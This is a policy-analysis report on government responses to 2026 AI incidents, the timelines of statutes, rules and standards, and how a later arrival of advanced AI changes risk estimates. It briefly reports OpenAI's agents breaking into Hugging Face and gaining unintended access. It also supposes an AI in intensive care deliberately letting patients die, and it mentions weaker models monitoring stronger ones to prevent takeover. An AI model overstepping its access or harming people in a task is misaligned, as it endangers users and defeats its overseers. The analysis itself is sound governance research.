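The takedown means the United States had more practical power over released models than its lack of a safety statute suggests. But export controls are meant to govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous test inside an American company. The administration was also in a wider dispute with Anthropic. In August a federal judge blocked the Defense Department from treating the company as a supply-chain security risk, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public statements. The takedown is therefore weak evidence that officials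 would act the same way against a dangerous model from a company they favoured.

### A testing framework that outsiders could not read

The June order gave officials two months to write the rules for voluntary testing. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the order, the method for measuring hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models it covers are classified, but the framework itself is not.

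A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

News reports have revealed some of its contents. It covers only models that developers keep on their own servers, according to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones, are exempt however capable they are. This is a serious gap, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

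Keeping parts of a hacking test secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. But secrecy about what the framework covers makes it harder to follow. Ball pointed out that most employees at AI companies lack security clearances, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered. The framework is also voluntary, so it doesn't meet the criterion of having rules in force.

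Earlier work helped the government respond to Mythos. Its testing centre had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, so it could sign agreements with three more companies within a month. Officials had not decided which agency should test models or which models should be covered, and those decisions took much longer. This fits the prepared response hypothesis, although the preparation was incomplete and the order added no binding duty.

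### What followed the breach

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three bills on frontier AI followed within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure.

- **The Secure AI Development Act**, introduced on 21 July, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.
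- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, introduced on 23 July, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, also introduced on 23 July, would create federal oversight of frontier developers.

Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the hacks. The timing supports that, but California's SB 1047 had already included a similar requirement in 2024.

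The breach also led to much public pressure. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked governments to preserve the option to "buy time" if AI became too dangerous, more than 50 public-interest groups urged Congress to investigate, and twenty House Democrats asked for hearings with the heads of AI companies. This pressure did not give the government new power over developers.

State officials could do more because they already had general consumer-protection laws. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was investigating whether OpenAI had violated a state law against deceptive business practices, and he ordered the company to hand over records on the breach, its earlier tests and any staff who had raised concerns. Marshall and 14 other attorneys general had also told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt similar tests. The state law let Marshall demand information, but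 it was not written for judging whether a frontier model is safe.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from gaining unintended access to computer systems;
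2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The promise about unintended access closely matches what went wrong in July, so the breach and the similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards probably influenced the text. But the Accord came five weeks before the midterm elections. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology, and that opposition to data centres had spread among voters of both parties. Trump might have wanted some kind of agreement even without the breach.

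The Accord goes further than the 2023 company pledges by calling for auditors and board committees. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Crowell & Moring warns that the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards could also raise antitrust concerns, because the law bars competitors from coordinating in ways that restrict the market. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would clarify how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models.

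### What the Accord had produced by December

By early December, the main results were a task force and a timetable. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

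On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Step | Date agreed |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
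| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Nine weeks after signing the Accord, the companies had deadlines for hiring auditors but no published audit results under it. That is not slow for a new auditing system. The auditors' independence and access to models will matter more than whether the companies meet the first deadline.

Other parts of the federal government also responded, without creating new duties for developers. The Justice Department formed an AI task force in November and, on 3 December, issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' efforts to control the AI they build or use. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) states that the guidance was not a new criminal law.

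In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI safety caucus. Lau and colleagues write that it plans to quickly assess the causes of AI failures and inform Congress's response. The planned channel for the United States and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

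The timing of American policy after the breach fits the crisis-response hypothesis. The hypothesis also predicts a jump in readiness, but that had not happened by December. No new federal law let officials stop a dangerous model or required companies to report incidents.

### Policies that were already under way

Several measures that look like responses to the breach came too early to have been caused by it. Illinois's governor, for example, signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

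The EU could fine frontier developers from 2 August 2026 because legislators chose that date two years earlier. The breach affected only what officials asked.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had published a draft on 4 June, seven weeks before they introduced the bill. The breach may have brought the bill more attention, but most of the drafting preceded it. Mythos is a more plausible influence, since Anthropic had announced it eight weeks before the draft, but the draft also borrowed heavily from state laws passed in 2025.

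On 14 July, two days before the disclosure, the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a centre for sharing information about software flaws found by AI. The announcement carried out an instruction in the June order, but if it had come a week later, people could easily have mistaken it for a reaction to the breach.

These dates are evidence against the claim that the breach caused most of the summer's policy. They also don't show that policy matures steadily, because Mythos contributed to the June order and perhaps to the Illinois law. They better fit prepared response, in which one event prompts work that is then available for the next.

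### What counts of bills and laws can show

The number of AI bills, regulations and laws in the US has risen quickly since ChatGPT's release. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, found 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. It counted 25 AI-related federal regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024. State AI laws rose from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024.

The increase in federal bills came in the first year after ChatGPT, which is consistent with a quick reaction. The state total grew by 82 in the second year, when none of the four shocks occurred. Policy may have been maturing steadily, or states may have been reacting late to ChatGPT, since many legislatures meet for only a few months a year and a bill often needs more than one session.

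The numbers also depend on what each organisation counts as an AI law. The technology industry's trade group counted 131 state AI laws in 2025, the same number that Stanford found for 2024. The two may use different definitions, so the matching totals are not reliable evidence that growth had stopped.

More importantly, these counts measure activity. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced at least four bills that a tracker might include, but only one of the four directly concerns the safety of frontier models. That bill would set up testing for them. The others would ban some AI models from federal agencies, make it easier for customers to switch between online services, and pay for worker training.

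AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a similar limitation. Its entry for the June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, correctly marks the document as enacted. But counting enacted documents would give an order inviting companies to volunteer the same weight as a law under which they can be fined.

AI may also be inflating the count by making bills easier to write. According to Politico reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, the office that drafts House legislation received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, 72% more than two years earlier, and has faced a wave of AI-drafted bills with legal errors. Some of that increase may be unrelated to AI, but a bill now takes less effort to write than in 2022, so the same number of bills may reflect less political interest.

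### Why it is hard to separate shocks from time

If capability shocks drive AI policy, binding rules should cluster soon after them. The three months after each of the four events cover 12 of the 48 months from ChatGPT's release to November 2026, so about a quarter of rules would fall within those periods by chance even if governments ignored shocks.

In that time, the US federal government, three states and the EU adopted five general sets of safety duties for frontier developers: Biden's reporting duty, the EU's AI Act, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Only one of the five, the Illinois law, came within three months of one of the four events, and it made that cutoff by one day. That is close to the number chance would produce.

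The result changes if the period after each shock lasts a year. Four of the five rules then fall within those periods, but the periods also cover about two-thirds of the four years. Two of those four rules, the California and New York laws, came in the year after DeepSeek released R1 but had little obvious connection to it. Five rules are too few to settle the question.

Faster AI progress makes it harder to tell whether shocks drive policy. If a notable shock occurs every four months, three-quarters of policies will come in the three months after one, even if officials never react to shocks. Capability, public concern and the number of trained officials have also all risen since 2022, so a researcher who finds more regulation in later years cannot easily tell which of them caused it.

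Elections also make it harder to tell what caused a policy change. R1 was released on the day the presidency changed hands in January 2025, and the 2026 midterms came less than four months after the breach. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act in 2027, some people will credit the breach and others the new Democratic majorities. Both could be right, since the incidents may have contributed to voters' concern about AI.

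Comparing governments gives better evidence than the American timeline alone that governments respond faster to a shock when they have prepared, because news of the breach reached all of them at the same time. The EU, which already had a law, responded within weeks. Britain took three months to propose a clause, and the United States still had no federal frontier AI law in December. Differences in political systems explain some of this, and the United States has more to lose from regulation because most of the companies are American.

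### A shock for which officials had an answer

Another capability shock came at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic said its models had found a new theoretical way to solve mathematical problems that some encryption relies on. It said nobody could yet use the method in a practical attack. Within days, the National Security Agency said leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some encryption systems, and the government urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption, according to the Associated Press's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

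Officials could immediately recommend a specific solution because NIST's standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were also useful against a threat from AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several other companies backed the government's advice in a joint statement. After Mythos, by contrast, the administration spent months deciding which models to cover and who should test them.

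This is the clearest example of a prepared response among the AI shocks, but the problem was easier because better encryption does not require any AI company to delay a product. The advice is also not binding on most organisations.

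## Which preparations fit into two, five or fifteen years?

Most preparations for advanced AI take more than a year, but few take as long as NIST's encryption standards did. Whether extra years help therefore depends on how long each preparation takes, when a government starts it and which steps have to come first.

### How long each instrument takes

An executive order is usually the quickest preparation, although there seems to be no published average for how long one takes. An official usually drafts the order, and the president's budget office sends it to other agencies for comment, according to Yale Journal on Regulation. Federal News Network reports that the lead time varies with the order's topic, complexity and urgency. The June 2026 order on AI testing took about a month from the first news reports to the signature, and it gave officials two more months to write the testing framework.

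Statutes take longer. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal AI documents, several of which took more than a year to enact. The longest gap between proposal and enactment was 664 days, or about 22 months. However, the paper's examples are minor provisions. The one that took 664 days concerns research fellowships at the National Weather Service, and another, which took 445 days, set up AI training for government purchasing staff. Legislators had little reason to fight over these provisions or to hurry them, so they are a weak guide to how long a contested safety law would take.

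Bills also expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so no bill can become law much more than 730 days after its introduction. Measuring from introduction therefore leaves out the years sponsors spend reintroducing failed bills. For example, Congress has been trying to pass a law on automated vehicles since 2017, but a bill introduced and passed in 2027 would count as taking less than a year.

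Most laws pass late in a Congress. Winter and Bullock count 27 bills that became law in 2023, and Legis1 counts 274 for the full two-year Congress, so about nine in ten came after the first year. In the 2019–20 Congress, 44% of new laws passed in the final two months, the highest share since at least 1973, according to Pew Research Center. A frontier AI bill introduced in January 2027 might therefore not pass until the last weeks of 2028.

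A statute often leaves the details to an agency, which then has to write a rule. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and publishes a final version. White House review of a rule typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. A major rule then can't take effect for another 60 days.

Estimates of the total time range from about one year to four, partly because researchers measure from different starting points and study different rules.

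- Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, but its sample includes a few rules that agencies issued almost instantly.
- Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* covers only rules with large economic effects. They took 2.4 years on average, and those finished in 2016 took 3.8 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains that this count starts when a rule first appears on the government's regulatory agenda.
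- GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office, found an average of about four years for 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample was not representative.

Rules on frontier AI would probably be among the slower ones. Cato found that the agency running Medicare typically needs just over a year to write a rule, while the workplace-safety agency, whose rules nearly always meet resistance from industry, averaged ten years each on four rules. Agencies can also be slow to start. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* found that the Federal Aviation Administration waited at least five years to start a quarter of the rules Congress had told it to write. Once it started, the median rule took two and a half years.

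Technical standards take even longer. Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body for frontier developers, said in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that an international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years, which he thought was far too long. His figure is a recollection about one standard, but it is consistent with the EU's experience. The first standard under the AI Act arrived five and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

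Britain's testing institute took about three years to assemble more than 100 technical staff, and the Montreal Protocol took effect about three and a half years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

### What could be working by 2028, 2031 or 2041

The table assumes that advanced AI arrives in December of 2028, 2031 or 2041, and that a government either starts preparing in December 2026 or waits for a shock one year before arrival. It uses the durations above, mostly from the United States, and assumes six months for an emergency rule, which an agency issues without first taking public comments. "Yes" means that the instrument would be in operation, though it might not be able to cope with advanced AI.

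| Instrument | Assumed time | Started now, arrival in 2028 | Started now, arrival in 2031 | Started now, arrival in 2041 | Started after a shock one year before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and agency instructions | 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency rule under an existing law | 6 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statute with duties that apply at once | 22 months | Yes, with 2 months to spare | Yes | Yes | Only if a bill is nearly ready |
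| Testing institute with 100 technical staff | 3 years | Partly | Yes | Yes | No, though a small team might run some tests |
| Treaty in force | 3½ years | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statute followed by an ordinary rule | 4 years 4 months | No | Yes, with 8 months to spare | Yes | No |
| International technical standard | 4½ years | No | Yes, with 6 months to spare | Yes | No |
| Statute, then rule, then standard | 8 years 10 months | No | No | Yes | No |

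The last column is the same for all three arrival dates. A government that waits for the shock has twelve months to prepare whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2041. The thirteen extra years help only if someone uses them to prepare before the shock.

Whether the statute and rule can be finished by 2031 depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rule takes four years instead of two and a half, the two together take 70 months and finish ten months late. If the agency also waits five years before starting, as the aviation agency sometimes did, they finish nearly six years late. Even with both delays, they would be finished by 2041. The harder task over fifteen years is to keep the rules up to date and the staff in place.

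The time these preparations take can also vary. Congress passed the 1962 drug amendments within three months of the thalidomide news, and a frightened legislature could act as quickly on AI, especially if it already had a bill to build on.

### Which steps have to wait for others

Some steps depend on the result of an earlier one. An agency cannot write a binding rule until a statute gives it the power, and a treaty cannot bind a country that has not ratified it. The durations of successive steps add up, unless a government can run the steps at the same time, in which case the total is the length of the longest step.

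In the table, a statute takes 22 months, a rule 30 and a standard 54. One after another, they take 106 months and would be finished in October 2035. But engineers don't need a statute to begin writing a standard. If they start now, while legislators work on the bill, the statute and rule are done after 52 months and the standard after 54, so all three are finished in June 2031, more than four years earlier.

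Hiring testers, agreeing on how to measure dangerous abilities and talking to other governments can also begin before a law passes, though some of this work may not fit the final law. For example, a standards committee might spend three years on models above a certain size, and legislators might then apply the law to companies instead. But redoing part of a standard usually takes less time than starting one late.

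The statute is the step most worth finishing early because it changes what an agency can do after a shock. American agencies can skip the usual comment period when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued at least 128 of them without a prior proposal, including 55 that responded to COVID-19. But good cause does not give an agency legal authority that Congress never granted. If Congress passed a frontier AI law by late 2028, an agency could respond to a shock in December 2030 with an emergency rule by mid-2031, whereas without that law Congress would have to act first.

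Emergency rules tend to be less polished. An earlier GAO review found that agencies asked for comments after issuing 77 such rules but never responded to the comments on 26 of them, even though agencies that did respond often improved their rules.

### Measures that shorten the path

**Drafting bills in advance** lets legislators do the slow work of writing and negotiation before the shock. The FRONTIER Act could be useful in this way even if it doesn't pass, as long as someone keeps the text up to date.

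**Standby emergency powers** go further, because the legislature votes before the emergency and an official only has to decide when to use them. One example is the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend work on a dangerous model, which would cut the legal delay from months to hours.

**Duties triggered by capability thresholds** are rules that take effect only when a model can do a specified thing. For example, a law might require stronger security as soon as any model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Developers would know their obligations in advance, and legislators who doubt that the danger is near could still vote for the law because it would cost nothing until a model reached the threshold. The trigger works only if someone tests models for the capability, and a company may have an incentive not to test.

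**Sunset clauses** end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which limits the harm from an early mistake. But the law may expire at a bad time. A law passed in December 2028 with a three-year limit would expire in December 2031, and it would need four renewals to remain in force until December 2041. If each renewal had a 90% chance of passing, the law would have about a 66% chance of lasting that long.

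**Incident reporting** gives governments an earlier start. Suppose a public disaster would come one year before advanced AI, but a company must report a similar near miss a year before the disaster. Officials would then have 24 months instead of 12, just enough for the statute in the table. Sending reports takes little effort. Winter and Bullock say the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Reading the reports, protecting them and acting on them would take the government more work.

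### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock combine several of these measures in the strategy they call radical optionality, which is to hold back from heavy regulation while building the ability to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

1. AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it.
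3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the necessary institutions takes years.

If all four are true, governments face a severe evidence dilemma. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend measures that are useful in many futures, such as company reporting, whistleblower protection, government testing and better security against theft. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts that the government could call in during an emergency. This would partly make up for the fact that nobody can train 100 testers in a year, though many of the experts would probably work for the companies under investigation.

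The strategy doesn't require believing that timelines are short. Someone whose best guess for the arrival of advanced AI is 2041 can accept the first assumption if they allow a modest chance that it arrives by 2036. The table supports the fourth assumption, since most of the instruments it lists take more than a year, which is all the time a late shock would leave.

The "radical" part is the budget, since Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost without limit on this capacity. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. That argument supports nearly any measure with some chance of working, so it doesn't help much in choosing which measures to fund. Governments are also short of things that more money can't provide quickly, such as experienced testers and time in the legislature.

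Preparations can become obsolete before anyone needs them. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping but soon became mostly irrelevant because of personal computers. They make a similar point about California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would have missed this very capable model, though it would still have covered the most expensive ones.

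They propose letting an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Judging by the federal figures, this would probably help less than they expect. Even at Cato's median of 13 months, an ordinary rule begun on the day of R1's release would have taken until February 2026. The law would have to give the agency a quicker procedure for updating thresholds.

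Misuse is the more serious objection. A government that can halt a dangerous model in a day can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal for this reason. They point to the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, where the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against an American company over its position in a contract negotiation. But they concede that officials might need to take the same kinds of action quickly in a real emergency.

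They argue that their own measures carry much less of this risk, because skill at testing models gives a government little extra power over its citizens. That is largely right, but a country that adopted only these measures would, like Britain, still have to wait for a statute after a shock. A narrow standby power would avoid that wait at less risk than a broad one. The FRONTIER Act, for example, already sets time limits on its orders, and lawmakers could also require a court to review every order within a week. Such limits are easier to agree on before an emergency than during one.

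## How much should a later arrival date lower an estimate of AI risk?

Suppose a forecaster moves their expected date for advanced AI from December 2029 to December 2039. How much this should lower their estimate of the risk depends on what happens in the ten extra years. Researchers and AI executives have given several reasons for valuing such time, some of which have little to do with governments.

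### What people expect extra years to buy

Forethought's research note on timelines relies partly on compound growth. The effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement to which many AI safety researchers belong, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its money and staff would grow two- to sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035. Forethought concedes that the movement could also fade away or lose its resources.

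Forethought expects that if advanced AI arrives later, progress just before it arrives will be slower. If AI is late because each improvement is hard to make, the last improvements will probably come slowly too. Slower progress would help researchers as well as governments, because the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, which works less well if capabilities jump suddenly. A forecaster could therefore lower an estimate of risk even if no legislature acted.

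But extra years also bring risks. Two contributors to the note, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be if AI never seized control, and both rated arrival in 2035 above arrival in 2027 or 2045. Mia estimated that the future would be 29% more valuable with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, and 93% more valuable than with arrival in 2045. They worried that a long wait would give authoritarian countries, especially China, more influence over AI. It would also leave more time for an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. They admitted that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

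MacAskill and Moorhouse are more concerned with how fast events will move once AI can do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. At ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People and institutions would not speed up to match. In 2020, for example, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required 15 days' notice.

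At that speed, if a legislature spent 22 months on a statute, technology would advance in that time by as much as it would have in more than 18 years at the old rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to do some of the preparation before the acceleration begins, including agreeing to share power and reforming slow institutions. If they are right, a later start is valuable mainly because governments will have so little time once the acceleration begins.

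The philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody should plan around a single date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who is told the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for better forecasts won't solve the problem either, because the uncertainty will probably last until only crude responses are possible.

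Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk may undervalue projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord warns that if 2035 comes without dramatic effects from AI, people may dismiss those who predicted such effects.

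### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for much less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote in September that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, provided that researchers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the passage in full and reports his two main reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

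The extra time Amodei wants would mostly help researchers, who can study today's models immediately. A government could barely pass one contested statute in two years. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Amodei therefore wants AI companies to agree on standards voluntarily while legislators work. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to bring in China and other authoritarian states.

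In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of AI companies had written that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace. They made the more modest request that the American government support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

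The letter and Amodei's essay treat the arrival date as something that people could change. This matters to a forecaster because the reason for a delay affects how reassuring it is. If the United States and China postponed advanced AI by ten years through an agreement they could verify, they would already have shown much of the readiness that the delay was meant to provide. If technical problems caused the same delay, governments might be no more ready at the end than at the start.

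### Why time and warnings may not be enough

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, doubts that governments could enforce a limit on the pace of AI. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei takes the SALT arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as his model, but those agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but a deal with China would need them in Chinese companies as well.

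Political support was also weak at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Even if companies did slow down, people disagree about how much the extra time would help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued in November that AI has no fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that this assumes careful engineering and moderate caution are enough. He thinks even the standards Anthropic wants the industry to copy are "woefully inadequate".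 If he is right, two years of better testing would lower the risk much less than Amodei hopes, and governments would need to spend the time preparing much stricter limits.

Other sceptics doubt that a warning will prompt governments to act. Some people campaigning to pause AI development argue that people recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care equipment deliberately lets several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people don't believe the finding.

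A near miss is even easier to misread, since officials can treat it as proof that the safeguards worked. An event can also increase demand for AI. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, scientists might never establish that AI had helped, and frightened governments would want to use AI to develop a vaccine. The campaigners' remedy is to persuade people before the event, which applies the reasoning of the prepared response hypothesis to public opinion instead of draft laws.

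### What European specialists expected

Ojanen and colleagues also asked their panel of European specialists, who stressed the importance of enforcement, whether governments would keep up with AI. They used a policy Delphi, a survey in which experts answer questions over several rounds to map where they disagree. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, which ended in June, and 12 answered both. In the first round, the panelists rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5 (very likely or very desirable).

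| Statement | Average likelihood | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Over the next ten years, AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Within five years, the EU's AI Office will be a powerful, well-resourced enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| By the end of the decade, treaties or international bodies will provide robust global governance of AI | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| In the next few years, safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 2.68 | 3.33 |

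The panel was most pessimistic about whether governments could keep pace with new technologies. Eighty-one percent thought it likely or very likely that governments would fall behind, and 86% considered that undesirable. One academic disagreed, arguing that regulation sets the values that new technologies have to meet, so it doesn't have to lag behind them.

These ratings are weak evidence about what would happen if advanced AI arrived late. Only one in seven invitees took part, and only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. The statement about pace also assumes that AI keeps developing quickly, which may not be true if advanced AI still hasn't arrived by 2039. But the ratings show that specialists who mostly favour regulation did not expect a decade to be enough.

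### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how much depends on what governments do with the extra years. All the numbers are invented:

*Risk = 20% × (1 − 0.5R)*

*R* is governance readiness when advanced AI arrives, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. This example assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with no readiness and 10% with complete readiness. If advanced AI arrived now, *R* would be 0.2 and the risk would be 18%. The example compares arrival in three years with arrival in thirteen.

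Under steady maturation, *R* starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a year, reaching 0.35 after three years and 0.85 after thirteen. If readiness instead grows only after a crisis, and no crisis comes, *R* stays at 0.2 however long the wait is.

The other two cases assume a 15% chance each year of a first shock. The chance of at least one shock is 39% within three years (1 − 0.85³) and 88% within thirteen (1 − 0.85¹³). A shock raises *R* to 0.7 in a prepared country, which cuts the risk from 18% to 13%. In an unprepared country, *R* reaches only 0.35, and the risk is 16.5%. For a prepared country facing arrival in three years, the average risk is 0.39 × 13% + 0.61 × 18%, or about 16.1%.

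| What happens to readiness | Risk, arrival in 3 years | Risk, arrival in 13 years | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady maturation | 16.5% | 11.5% | 5.0 |
| No growth without a crisis, and no crisis | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0 |
| Possible shock, prepared country | 16.1% | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Possible shock, unprepared country | 17.4% | 16.7% | 0.7 |

The ten extra years lower the risk by zero to five percentage points. In both shock cases, the later date raises the chance of a shock before arrival by the same large amount. The prepared country gains more than three times as much from the delay because a shock raises its readiness by 0.5 instead of 0.15. A prepared country with three years faces slightly less risk (16.1%) than an unprepared one with thirteen (16.7%).

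The results also depend on how much governance can reduce the risk. If complete readiness cut the risk by only a fifth instead of half, the fall under steady maturation would shrink from five points to two. A forecaster who expects most of the reduction in risk to come from technical research should use a smaller number like this and count the benefits of that research separately.

Even with the original numbers, better governance alone could not justify cutting an estimate from 18% to 9%, because the risk is still 10% when governments are completely ready. A forecaster who halves the estimate must be relying partly on something else, such as slower progress or better alignment methods.

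Ord's advice to plan for a range of dates also changes the calculation. Someone who gives arrival in three years a 20% chance and arrival in thirteen years an 80% chance should average the two results, weighted by those probabilities. For the prepared country, that gives 14.1%, compared with 13.6% if the person used only the more likely date.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the possibility that readiness declines over time. If readiness fell by 0.01 a year and no shock came, a later date would increase the risk, from 18.3% with arrival in three years to 19.3% with arrival in thirteen. More capable systems might also raise the 20% figure, since they could do more damage if they failed.

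A shock can also come too late for anyone to act on it, or do so much damage that nobody can learn from it. The next table changes one assumption at a time for the prepared country.

| Assumption | Risk, arrival in 3 years | Risk, arrival in 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Readiness fades by 0.05 a year after a shock, to no lower than 0.2, and each new shock restores it to 0.7 | 16.2% | 15.3% |
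| A shock helps only if it comes at least two years before advanced AI | 17.3% | 13.8% |
| One shock in 50 is itself a catastrophe | 16.9% | 16.9% |

Fading readiness reduces the benefit of the later date from 2.5 points to about one. If some shocks are catastrophes in themselves, a yearly chance of catastrophe of only 0.3% is enough to eliminate the benefit, because the risk from ten more years of exposure cancels out the better preparation. Forethought's contributors had this risk in mind when they worried about pandemics and wars before advanced AI arrives.

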